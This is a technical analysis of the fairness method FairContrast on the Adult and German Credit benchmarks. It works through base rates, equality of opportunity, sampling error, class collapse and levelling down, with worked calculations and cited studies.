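The answer depends on the base rates, meaning the share of each group who are high earners. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners after removing incomplete records, calculated from the group sizes in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives 30.4% and 10.9%. Beutel and colleagues print 16.5% for women, but this must be an error, because they also report that women make up 15% of high earners, which implies about 11%.

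Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 7% for both sexes. It satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap is

(0.60 − 0.07) × (0.31 − 0.11) = 0.106.

This is four times the gap reported for the supervised version. To get a gap of 0.0255 while keeping both true positive rates at 60%, the model has to treat low earners differently by sex. If it wrongly approves 5% of low-earning men, it approves 22.05% of all men:

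0.31 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.05 = 0.2205.

It must then approve 19.5% of women. High-earning women account for only 6.6 percentage points of that, so the other 12.9 must come from low-earning women, who are 89% of all women. Their false positive rate would be about 14.5% (0.129 / 0.89), nearly three times the men's.

A method that only equalised true positive rates, as the pairing is meant to do, would also hardly change the parity gap that Tayebi and colleagues report. Only 11% of the women are high earners, so raising women's true positive rate by 10 points raises their approval rate by only 1.1 points. Beutel and colleagues' uncorrected network had a 5.9-point gap in true positive rates and a parity gap of 0.1911. If high-earning women had the lower rate, approving enough of them to equalise the rates would reduce the parity gap by only about 0.006.

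The supervised version reduced the parity gap by 0.16. Even raising women's true positive rate from 60% to 100% would account for only 0.044 of that reduction, so most of it must come from approving fewer men or more low-earning women.

### Three models with the same published figures

The reported accuracy rules out some possibilities but is not enough to determine whether equality of opportunity was reached. If men are 67% of the sample and the base rates are 31% and 11%, each model below has an accuracy of 84.4% and a parity gap of 0.0255.

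| | Equal rates | Higher rate for women | Higher rate for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, men | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| True positive rate, women | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| False positive rate, men | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate, women | 11.6% | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| Accuracy for men | 84.2% | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy for women | 84.8% | 91.1% | 80.5% |

The gap in true positive rates could therefore be zero, 25 points in women's favour or 20 points in men's favour.

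Of the models that match FairContrast's published figures, one with a higher true positive rate for women is more plausible than one with equal rates. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, which implies about 81% for men. A model with equal true positive rates would need to be at least 83% accurate for men to match FairContrast's figures, even if it never wrongly approved a low-earning man. FairContrast would then have to classify men better than an ordinary model trained only for accuracy, while classifying women much worse. A model with a higher rate for women could match the figures without classifying men better than the ordinary model.

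If anything, the published figures suggest that high-earning women were more likely than high-earning men to get the favourable prediction. That would violate equality of opportunity in the opposite direction from the one the method was designed to correct. The evidence is indirect, however, because a good neural network may classify men better than logistic regression does.

The InfoNCE version has a larger parity gap, 0.1201, but it might be closer to equality of opportunity. For example, if the true positive rate were 60% for both men and women, and the false positive rates were 7% for men and 5% for women, the parity gap would be 0.124. Confirming this would require the true positive rates.

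Ding and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can satisfy demographic parity and still violate equality of opportunity. They reconstructed the Adult dataset with exact incomes so that they could vary the threshold between low and high earners from $6,000 to about $70,000. When they trained a model to satisfy demographic parity, its violation of equality of opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. Adult's original threshold of $50,000 is near the top of that range.

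A small parity gap can also come from a model that rarely predicts the favourable outcome for anyone. Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult without any fairness method and got a parity gap of 0.0555. The model correctly identified only 30% of the high-earning men and 32% of the high-earning women, and its accuracy was 78.6%. FairContrast is much more accurate, so rare favourable predictions can't fully explain its small gap, but predicting high incomes for fewer men could be part of the explanation.

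### Where the unfairness goes when accuracy stays the same

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that makes the same point for scores. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

w₁D₁ + w₀D₀ + M = MSE × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)].

D₁ is the difference between the groups' average scores among favourable cases, and D₀ is the same difference among unfavourable cases. M measures how much actual outcomes differ between people in different groups who have the same score. MSE is the mean squared error of the score. The weight w₁ is the share of favourable cases in the population, multiplied by each group's share of those cases, and w₀ is the corresponding product for unfavourable cases.

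If a method leaves the mean squared error unchanged, the right side stays the same, so the method can only move unfairness between the three terms on the left. Elzayn and Goldin confirmed in experiments on benchmark data that many fairness methods mostly do this.

On Adult, with A = 1 for women, w₁ is about 0.03 and w₀ about 0.18. With a mean squared error of 0.1, the right side is about −0.023. If a score is calibrated within each sex and has the same average for high-earning women and men, it must therefore average about 13 points lower for low-earning women than for low-earning men. To remove that difference too, the score would have to be miscalibrated, so that the same score would mean a lower chance of a high income for a woman than for a man.

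FairContrast had almost the same accuracy as the plain network, so it may have made this kind of exchange. In the example with equal true positive rates, 90% of the men predicted to be high earners are high earners, compared with 37% of the women predicted to be. The equation does not prove that the exchange happened, because it applies to mean squared error rather than accuracy, and nobody has reported how well FairContrast's scores are calibrated.

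### Sampling error on German Credit

Tayebi and colleagues do not report true positive rates for German Credit, and the dataset is too small for those rates to show much. According to Le Quy and colleagues, it contains 190 people aged 25 or under, of whom 42.1% are bad credit risks, which leaves 110 with good outcomes. The FairContrast paper does not state the size of its test set, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes testing on 20% to 30% of the data as standard. A 20% test set would have 200 people, including about 22 young people with good outcomes and 118 older ones.

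The standard error of a true positive rate t measured on n favourable cases is √(t(1 − t)/n). If the true rate is 80% in both groups, this gives

- √(0.8 × 0.2 / 22) = 0.085 for young people
- √(0.8 × 0.2 / 118) = 0.037 for older people
- √(0.085² + 0.037²) = 0.093 for the gap between them.

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 18 points in each direction, so a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 15 points. A single young borrower would change the young group's rate by 4.5 points.

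Running the experiment with five random seeds doesn't solve this. If all five runs use the same test set, they show how much the result depends on the randomness of training, but not how it would change with other borrowers. Cross-validation would help more because it splits the data into parts and tests on each in turn, which uses all 110 young people with good outcomes. The interval would shrink to about 8 points in each direction, which is still wide.

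There is also reason to doubt that the published German Credit figures are averages. Nine of the ten accuracies are whole or half percentages, as they would be for single runs on 200 people, where each person counts for half a percentage point. Averages over five such runs would come in steps of 0.1, so nine out of ten would be very unlikely to land on a whole or half percentage. Tayebi and colleagues do say in one place that the table shows the "best accuracy", although elsewhere they describe the figures as averages.

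The parity gap of 0.0099 is also smaller than such a test set can measure reliably. With 38 young and 162 older people, and about three-quarters of each group approved, the gap's standard error is about 0.08. A model with no true gap would show a gap of 0.0099 or less only about one time in ten. The largest of five gaps would be that small only by a very unlikely chance, or if the runs produced nearly the same decisions about the same people.

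Adult is much larger, with 48,842 records, but only the high earners count towards the true positive rate. A 20% test set contains about 350 high-earning women and 2,000 high-earning men. At a true positive rate of 60%, the interval for the gap between them is about ±5.5 points. One test set of this size could reveal a large gap, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 2 points from one of 5.

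Researchers have methods for reporting this uncertainty. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives confidence intervals for several fairness measures, including equality of opportunity, from small samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, is unreliable for extremely small groups.

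Different training runs can also produce different decisions for the same person. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found this so widespread that it questions whether fairness and accuracy figures have much practical value. That doubt seems too pessimistic for large datasets, but the variation between runs is a good reason to publish the results of every run instead of only the mean and maximum.

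### What the benchmarks represent

More than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult by 2021, according to Ding and colleagues. They traced its records to a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau and found that its $50,000 income threshold makes it an unusual test. The median income in their data was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be very accurate for women by predicting an income below $50,000 for nearly all of them, whereas in many real applications models are less accurate for the disadvantaged group.

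When Ding and colleagues set the income threshold near $25,000, satisfying demographic parity or equality of opportunity reduced accuracy much more than at $50,000. FairContrast's drop of 0.1 points in accuracy on Adult may therefore be a poor guide to how much accuracy it would lose on other tasks.

The German Credit records date from 1973 to 1975, and *Representation Fidelity* (2026) notes that they overrepresent bad credit risks. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the standard benchmarks, including Adult and German Credit, for contrived tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. For example, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests fairness methods on Adult, a credit dataset and COMPAS.

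Simson and colleagues measured how much the choice of data affects the results of fairness methods. They applied seven methods, including group-specific thresholds, and an uncorrected baseline to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With five random splits each, this gave 5,440 models. Many of the corrections changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01, and no method was consistently the best. The results depended partly on how easily the other features predicted the protected attribute. None of the seven methods was contrastive, but the variation across datasets suggests that three datasets are too few to rank methods reliably.

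Results can vary even within one task. Ding and colleagues trained separate models to predict income in each American state. Adjusting thresholds to reach demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by almost 5 in others. A model that met the criterion in one state often did not meet it in another.

### A fair test against thresholds

Tayebi and colleagues did not compare FairContrast with adjusted thresholds, the simplest alternative and, on the evidence of Cruz and Hardt, a very strong one. On Adult, FairContrast reduced the parity gap between men and women by 16 points and lost 0.1 points of accuracy, which would be remarkable if it held up. In Ding and colleagues' nationwide income data, adjusting thresholds reduced the parity gap between white and Black people from 17.7 points to 0.3, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. Kim and colleagues' matching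 method was only 81.0% accurate on Adult at a parity gap of 3.3 points.

Differences in data preparation could explain part of this. Logistic regression on Adult was 85% accurate for Ding and colleagues but 78.6% for Le Quy and colleagues, a bigger difference than most fairness methods make. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same records, features and data splits for both methods.

The developer should also apply the same criterion to both methods and give them the same information. The developer would train the plain network and FairContrast, then use validation data to choose thresholds for the plain network that give the same gap in true positive rates as FairContrast. Testing both on untouched data would then show which is more accurate at that level of fairness. FairContrast's score should get the same threshold adjustment, because a better score does not necessarily mean a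 fairer representation.

The FairContrast paper does not state whether its encoder receives the protected attribute as an input. If the encoder does, FairContrast loses much of its legal advantage over group-specific thresholds. Otherwise, the comparison should also include a threshold rule that estimates the group from the other features instead of using the attribute itself.

The test needs many more favourable cases than Adult or German Credit contains. Ding and colleagues' nationwide income task has 1,664,500 records from 2018, 37% of them for people earning more than $50,000. A 20% test set would contain about 123,000 high earners. Even if only a quarter of them were women, the standard error of the women's true positive rate would be about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to show whether pairing had closed the gap.

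## How can pairing reduce accuracy within each class?

On the Adult data, FairContrast's overall accuracy was 0.1 points below the plain network's, but this is weak evidence about accuracy within each class. About 24% of the people in Adult are high earners, so a model could misclassify another 10% of them and still have about the same overall accuracy if it classified another 3.2% of the low earners correctly. Tayebi and colleagues do not report accuracy for either class.

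Pairing can lower accuracy within a class by erasing differences between people with the same outcome or discarding features that matter in only one group. It can also make predictions worse for the better-served group instead of improving them for the other group, or rely too heavily on a few people from the smaller group.

### Class collapse

Training on random partners pulls each class towards a single point, and the negatives push back. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out when the pull wins. They study a mixture of two losses:

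(1 − β) × supervised loss + β × self-supervised loss.

The supervised loss pulls the anchor towards the rest of its class, and the self-supervised loss only towards altered copies of itself. Suppose there are m classes with n members each, and write E for exp(m / ((m − 1)τ)), where τ is the temperature. The representations that minimize the mixture avoid class collapse if and only if

β > (mn − 1 + E) / (mn − n + nE).

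With two large classes, this simplifies to β > 2 / (1 + exp(2/τ)), which is about 0.24 at a temperature of 1.

A short calculation gives the same number. Let a be the similarity of two members of the same class. In the best arrangement, the two classes lie on opposite sides, so members of different classes have a similarity of −a. At τ = 1, the loss is then, apart from a constant,

−(1 − β) × a + log(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ).

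At a = 1, where each class is a single point, the slope of this function is β − 0.24. If β is below 0.24, the loss keeps falling until all members of a class coincide. If β is 0.5, the loss is lowest at a = 0.55, and the members of a class stay apart. The threshold rises with the temperature, from 0.04 at τ = 0.5 to 0.54 at τ = 2.

FairContrast uses a temperature of 1 and has no self-supervised term, so β is 0. But the theorem assumes that the classes are equally large, all representations have length 1 and almost as many dimensions as there are samples, and training finds the exact minimum. Adult has three low earners for every high earner, and FairContrast also trains on cross-entropy. So 0.24 is a poor guide to the exact weight FairContrast would need, although the effect probably goes in the same direction. Lee and colleagues found that their formula predicted the spread within classes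 well in a real image network, even though it had far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires.

They also measured the harm from collapse by training a network on 100 classes of photographs at a temperature of 0.1, then training simple classifiers on its representations for 11 other image tasks.

| Weight of the self-supervised loss, β | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on the new tasks |
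|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

Near-collapse lowered accuracy by about one point compared with the best mixture, while training without any class labels lowered it by six. Collapse reduced accuracy more on some tasks that need fine distinctions, such as identifying bird species, where accuracy was 36.05% with β = 0 and 38.48% with β = 0.5.

Collapse need not hurt the task the model was trained on. If all repayers are at one point and all defaulters at another, the head classifies everyone correctly. But if the encoder puts some people at the wrong point, nothing in the representation distinguishes doubtful cases from clear ones. The lender then has little more than a yes or a no for each applicant. It could raise a group's true positive rate only by approving rejected applicants at random, which would let in many more defaulters than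 lowering the threshold on a graded score.

### Features that training unlearns or never learns

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trace collapse partly to the way networks learn. They give the example of a model that learns to separate dogs from cats but may lose track of which animals are fluffy. For a simple linear model, they prove that minimizing the supervised contrastive loss forces collapse only on the training data. Some encoders with the lowest possible loss still separate fluffy dogs from other dogs in new data, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Ordinary training tends to favour simple solutions like that one.

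They then trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, using only 20 broad classes as labels, and tested whether its representations distinguished the 100 narrower classes. Accuracy on the narrow classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. Mixing in a self-supervised loss with a weight of 20% raised the final accuracy on the narrow classes from 26% to 41%.

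High-earning women in different lines of work are like the narrow classes. An encoder could stop representing the differences between them while its income predictions became more accurate, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would not notice.

Self-supervised training has the opposite weakness, which Xue and colleagues call feature suppression. Features that make samples easy to tell apart can keep a model from learning harder features that matter for the task. To test this, they added a random signal, unrelated to the image's content, to each CIFAR-100 image.

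| Loss | Accuracy on broad classes | Accuracy on narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.10% | 28.13% |
| Self-supervised | 52.32% | 34.11% |
| Mixture, 80% supervised | 63.94% | 35.72% |

The mixture was best on both. Larger representations also reduced the suppression. Making the network 32 times wider raised self-supervised accuracy on broad classes from 24% to 57%.

Sex could be an easy feature for matching FairContrast's same-group pairs. An encoder with limited capacity might use it to match two low-earning women and neglect subtler information about their work. The cross-entropy term counteracts this because it rewards features that predict income. Nobody has measured how the two effects balance on tables of personal data.

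### Merit that shows in different features

Suppose different features indicate reliability in men and in women. Feature u might be many years with one employer, and feature v might be regular saving.

| | Share with u | Share with v |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | 90% | 30% |
| Men who would default | 10% | 30% |
| Women who would repay | 30% | 90% |
| Women who would default | 30% | 10% |

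The four rows are equally common, and u and v are independent within each row. Each of the three rules below has the same error rates for men and women, so each satisfies equality of opportunity.

| Approve a person with | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| u if a man, v if a woman | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| u or v | 93% | 37% | 78% |
| Both u and v | 27% | 3% | 62% |

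"u or v" is the most accurate rule for a model that cannot distinguish men from women. It classifies slightly more of the repayers correctly than the group-aware rule, but accuracy among defaulters falls from 90% to 63%. This drop comes from people who have only one of the two features. Of those with u alone, 90% of the men would repay but only 10% of the women, and a group-blind model has to give them all the same prediction.

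Pairing could lead an encoder to this rule. An encoder that cannot distinguish men from women can still align those who repay by recording only how many of the two features each person has. Among repayers of each sex, 27% have both features, 66% have one and 7% have neither. The alignment is therefore perfect, but the head can then do no better than "u or v".

The encoder can avoid the loss if each person's sex is an input or can be inferred from other features. It can then apply the test for that person's sex and record only the result in Z. Since 90% of reliable men and 90% of reliable women pass their own test, the representations are aligned and no accuracy is lost. More generally, if the other features determine the group, a model without the protected attribute can compute anything that a model with it can, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) state in *Does mitigating ML's impact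 disparity require treatment disparity?* They add that such a model should be just as legally suspect as one that uses the attribute openly.

Guessing a person's sex from the other features improves accuracy even if some guesses are wrong. If the guess is right 90% of the time, for reliable and unreliable people alike, applying the test for the guessed sex gives a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 12%. Accuracy is 86%, much closer to that of the group-aware rule than to that of the blind one.

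It is unclear how often real groups differ this much. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared many fairness methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. One method used a separate classifier for each group, which should help if each group needs its own features. It was less accurate than the single model on six of the seven datasets. Either the groups mostly shared the useful features, or the separate classifiers had too little data to benefit from the differences. Features may differ more between groups in lending or hiring than in photographs.

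### Reordering people within a group

Because the rule guesses each person's sex imperfectly, it treats reliable people of the same sex differently. It approves 90% of the reliable men it classifies as men but only 30% of those it classifies as women. Likewise, it approves 90% of the reliable women it classifies as women but only 30% of those it classifies as men. The true positive rate is still 84% for both sexes, so the rule satisfies equality of opportunity while penalizing people who are untypical of their sex.

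Lipton and colleagues found this effect in methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in the finished model. In their simulated hiring data, past employers hired only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. A model trained to equalize hiring rates learned to favour long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it accepted some long-haired men with too little experience for the past employers to have hired them.

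Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. When the training method corrected for the bias, the model rejected 43 students in the test data whom it would otherwise have admitted, including five women, even though the correction was supposed to help women.

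A separate threshold for each group cannot do this, because it keeps the order of scores within each group. On the admissions data, thresholds also came slightly closer to parity at the same accuracy. The ratio of women's to men's admission rates was 78.3% with thresholds and 77.6% with the training method, compared with 71.4% without correction.

Lipton and colleagues studied demographic parity and note that their results do not directly apply to equality of opportunity, but the mechanism could still affect pairing. If an encoder has to make high-earning women resemble high-earning men without receiving sex as an input, it may change the scores of people whose other features are typical of women, instead of the scores of women.

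Changing the order can also improve the ranking. A score based only on u ranks women no better than chance, so a model that learned to use v for them would rank them better. The test is whether, within each group, people with higher scores are still more likely to have the favourable outcome.

### Levelling down

Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates but does not set their level. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each group, and the means are 2 for favourable men, 1 for favourable women, 0 for unfavourable men and −1 for unfavourable women.

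| Thresholds (men, women) | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 84%, 50% | 16%, 2% |
| 1, 0 | 84%, 84% | 16%, 16% |
| 2, 1 | 50%, 50% | 2%, 2% |

The second and third rows both satisfy the criterion. In the second, more reliable women get loans and men are unaffected. In the third, no additional woman gets a loan, and about 40% of the reliable men who would have got one are refused.

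Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from political philosophy. They object to it most strongly when the lost accuracy has value in itself. If a cancer screening system misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients, a developer can equalize the rates by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

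Developers who would never choose this deliberately can still end up with some of it, because methods usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion, and changing uncertain decisions, in either group, reduces accuracy the least. In the example, with the base rates of the Adult dataset (31% for men and 11% for women), a lender interested only in accuracy would approve 73% of the reliable men and 48% of the reliable women. The most accurate way to equalize the rates sets both at 67%. The women's rate rises by 19 percentage points and the men's falls by 6, although lowering the men's rate does nothing to raise the women's.

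Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern on the real Adult data, using example code from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. When they constrained the true positive rates, the rate rose for women and fell for men.

Pairing can have a similar effect through the shared representation. If the encoder moves men who are very likely to be high earners to the same place as women whose incomes are harder to predict, the head must give them all the same intermediate score. Some of the men may then fall below the threshold. Because both groups share one encoder, helping the women may require this loss for the men, which is not the case with separate thresholds.

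Experiments on images suggest that fairness methods can reduce accuracy even for the worse-served group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of methods on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, averaging the results over 13 prediction tasks. The existing methods narrowed the gaps between groups but lowered accuracy for both groups, and all but one lowered the true positive rate.

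Their explanation is that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly. A perfect classifier has equal true positive rates, so a constraint on the training data has nothing to correct. The gap in true positive rates appears only on new data, and a method can narrow it there by making the model worse for everyone. At the extreme, a model that guesses at random satisfies equality of opportunity. This explanation probably applies less to the Adult dataset, where people with similar records often have different incomes and even a good model makes many mistakes on the training data.

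Zietlow and colleagues had some success with synthetic images, especially of whichever group the model classified worst. When they treated each combination of sex and outcome as a group and trained on 160,000 photographs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With only men and women as groups and 10,000 photographs, the worst group's accuracy rose slightly but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so improving accuracy for the worse-off group is a different goal from equality of opportunity.

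Tan and colleagues ran the most relevant test of pairing, because they included Park and colleagues' contrastive method with same-group negatives. Compared with the tuned ordinary model, the method raised accuracy for both groups on four datasets, raised it for one group but lowered it for the other on one, and lowered it for both on two. (For the two medical datasets, they measured ranking quality instead of accuracy.) On CelebA, where the task was to recognize wavy hair, the method raised the equalized odds score from 81.9 to 85.5 out of 100, but lowered overall accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6% and accuracy in the worse-served group from 83.8% to 82.6%.

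These results favour contrastive methods, since harm to both groups was the exception. But they somewhat understate the risk of harm, because Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation data to avoid harming either group. Ordinary random distortions of the training images, with no fairness term, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets, but there is no equally reliable way to distort table rows.

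Levelling down can also reverse the original gap. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) describes a logistic regression with true positive rates of 62% for men and 49% for women. As a training method tightened the limit on the gap in approval rates, men's true positive rate fell and women's rose by less, until women's was higher. FairContrast's published figures on Adult suggest the same reversal.

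### Few partners for many men

In the Adult dataset, each high-earning woman is paired with nearly six high-earning men on average. If the program picked each man's partner at random once and kept it, about one woman in sixteen would be paired with ten or more men.

Repeating a person in several pairs adds no information about that person's group. Among 100 high earners, the encoder moves the representations of the 85 men towards a target that depends on only 15 women. The average of 15 people varies more than twice as much from sample to sample as the average of 85. If several of those women have something unusual in common, such as the same employer, the encoder may learn to treat it as a sign of merit.

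Labelling errors spread in the same way. If the records wrongly list a low-earning woman as a high earner, the loss pulls nearly six men towards her representation in every pass. The encoder may then place some high-earning men closer to low earners, which lowers accuracy among the favourable cases of the larger group. The same error about a man affects only one cross-group pair.

The size of the problem depends more on the number of different partners than on the ratio. An 80% training set from Adult contains about 1,400 high-earning women, enough for most peculiarities to average out over many passes. German Credit has a similar ratio, with 5.4 older borrowers with good outcomes for each younger one. But an 80% training set from German Credit contains only about 88 of these younger borrowers, so one wrong label affects more than 1% of possible partners.

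Adversarial experiments by Beutel and colleagues suggest that a model can tolerate a lot of repetition. When the adversary had 2,000 examples, training used each one about 1,600 times, compared with roughly 100 times for a record in the main training set, and the gaps still narrowed on new data. But accuracy usually fell, and the experiments cannot show how much of the loss came from repetition and how much from hiding sex. Also, an adversary only has to recognize a group, whereas pairing uses each repeated woman as a target for other people's representations.

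### Ways to protect accuracy

Tayebi and colleagues rely on same-group pairs for accuracy within subgroups, but these pairs are only a partial remedy because they preserve information that distinguishes groups more than information that distinguishes people within a group.

A self-supervised term directly protects differences within a group. In the simplest version that Lee and colleagues analyse, each person's only positive is their own unaltered representation. Its similarity to itself is always 1, so the term only pushes other people's representations away. FairContrast could add this term without creating altered table rows. A lower temperature would also make collapse less likely, but it would often weaken the pull between the groups.

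The push can lead an encoder to record people's sex, because that is one way to spread them out. Chi and colleagues avoid rewarding this by comparing a text only with others that have the same outcome and protected attribute. Lee and colleagues warn that a related loss, which compares samples only within their class, can on its own leave members of one class less similar to each other than to members of another. A small weight alongside the supervised loss should limit this risk, but the developer would have to check that the classes remain separate.

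Closer matching, for example by optimal transport, would also reduce the pressure to shrink a class, but the choice of what to compare matters. If u marks reliable men and v marks reliable women, matching on the raw features pairs a man who has u with a woman who has u, although u is not evidence that she is reliable. A better method would be to train a group-aware model first, then match favourable men and women by the rank of their predicted scores within their own group. A man with strong evidence of reliability would then be paired with a woman whose evidence is equally strong, whatever features it came from. This method requires the protected attribute only during training.

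None of these measures rules out levelling down, so the developer also has to report each group's true and false positive rates before and after the correction. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a single gap between groups does not show which of them gained or lost.

The false positive rates are necessary because a model can also equalize opportunity by approving nearly everyone. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a system that predicts which students are on track and which need help. One correction brought the gap between men's and women's true positive rates within the chosen limit of 5 points by raising both rates above 99%. But the share of struggling students the system classified as on track rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. These misclassified students would be missing from their advisers' lists of students who need help.

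Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. In the example with Adult's base rates, the lender could require a true positive rate of at least 73%, the level men already had. Men would lose nothing, and women's true positive rate would rise from 48% to 73% instead of to 67%. Women's false positive rate would rise from 2% before any correction to 8%, compared with 6% under the most accurate equal rates. The lender could meet a minimum true positive rate alone by approving everyone, so it should also set a maximum false positive rate for each group.
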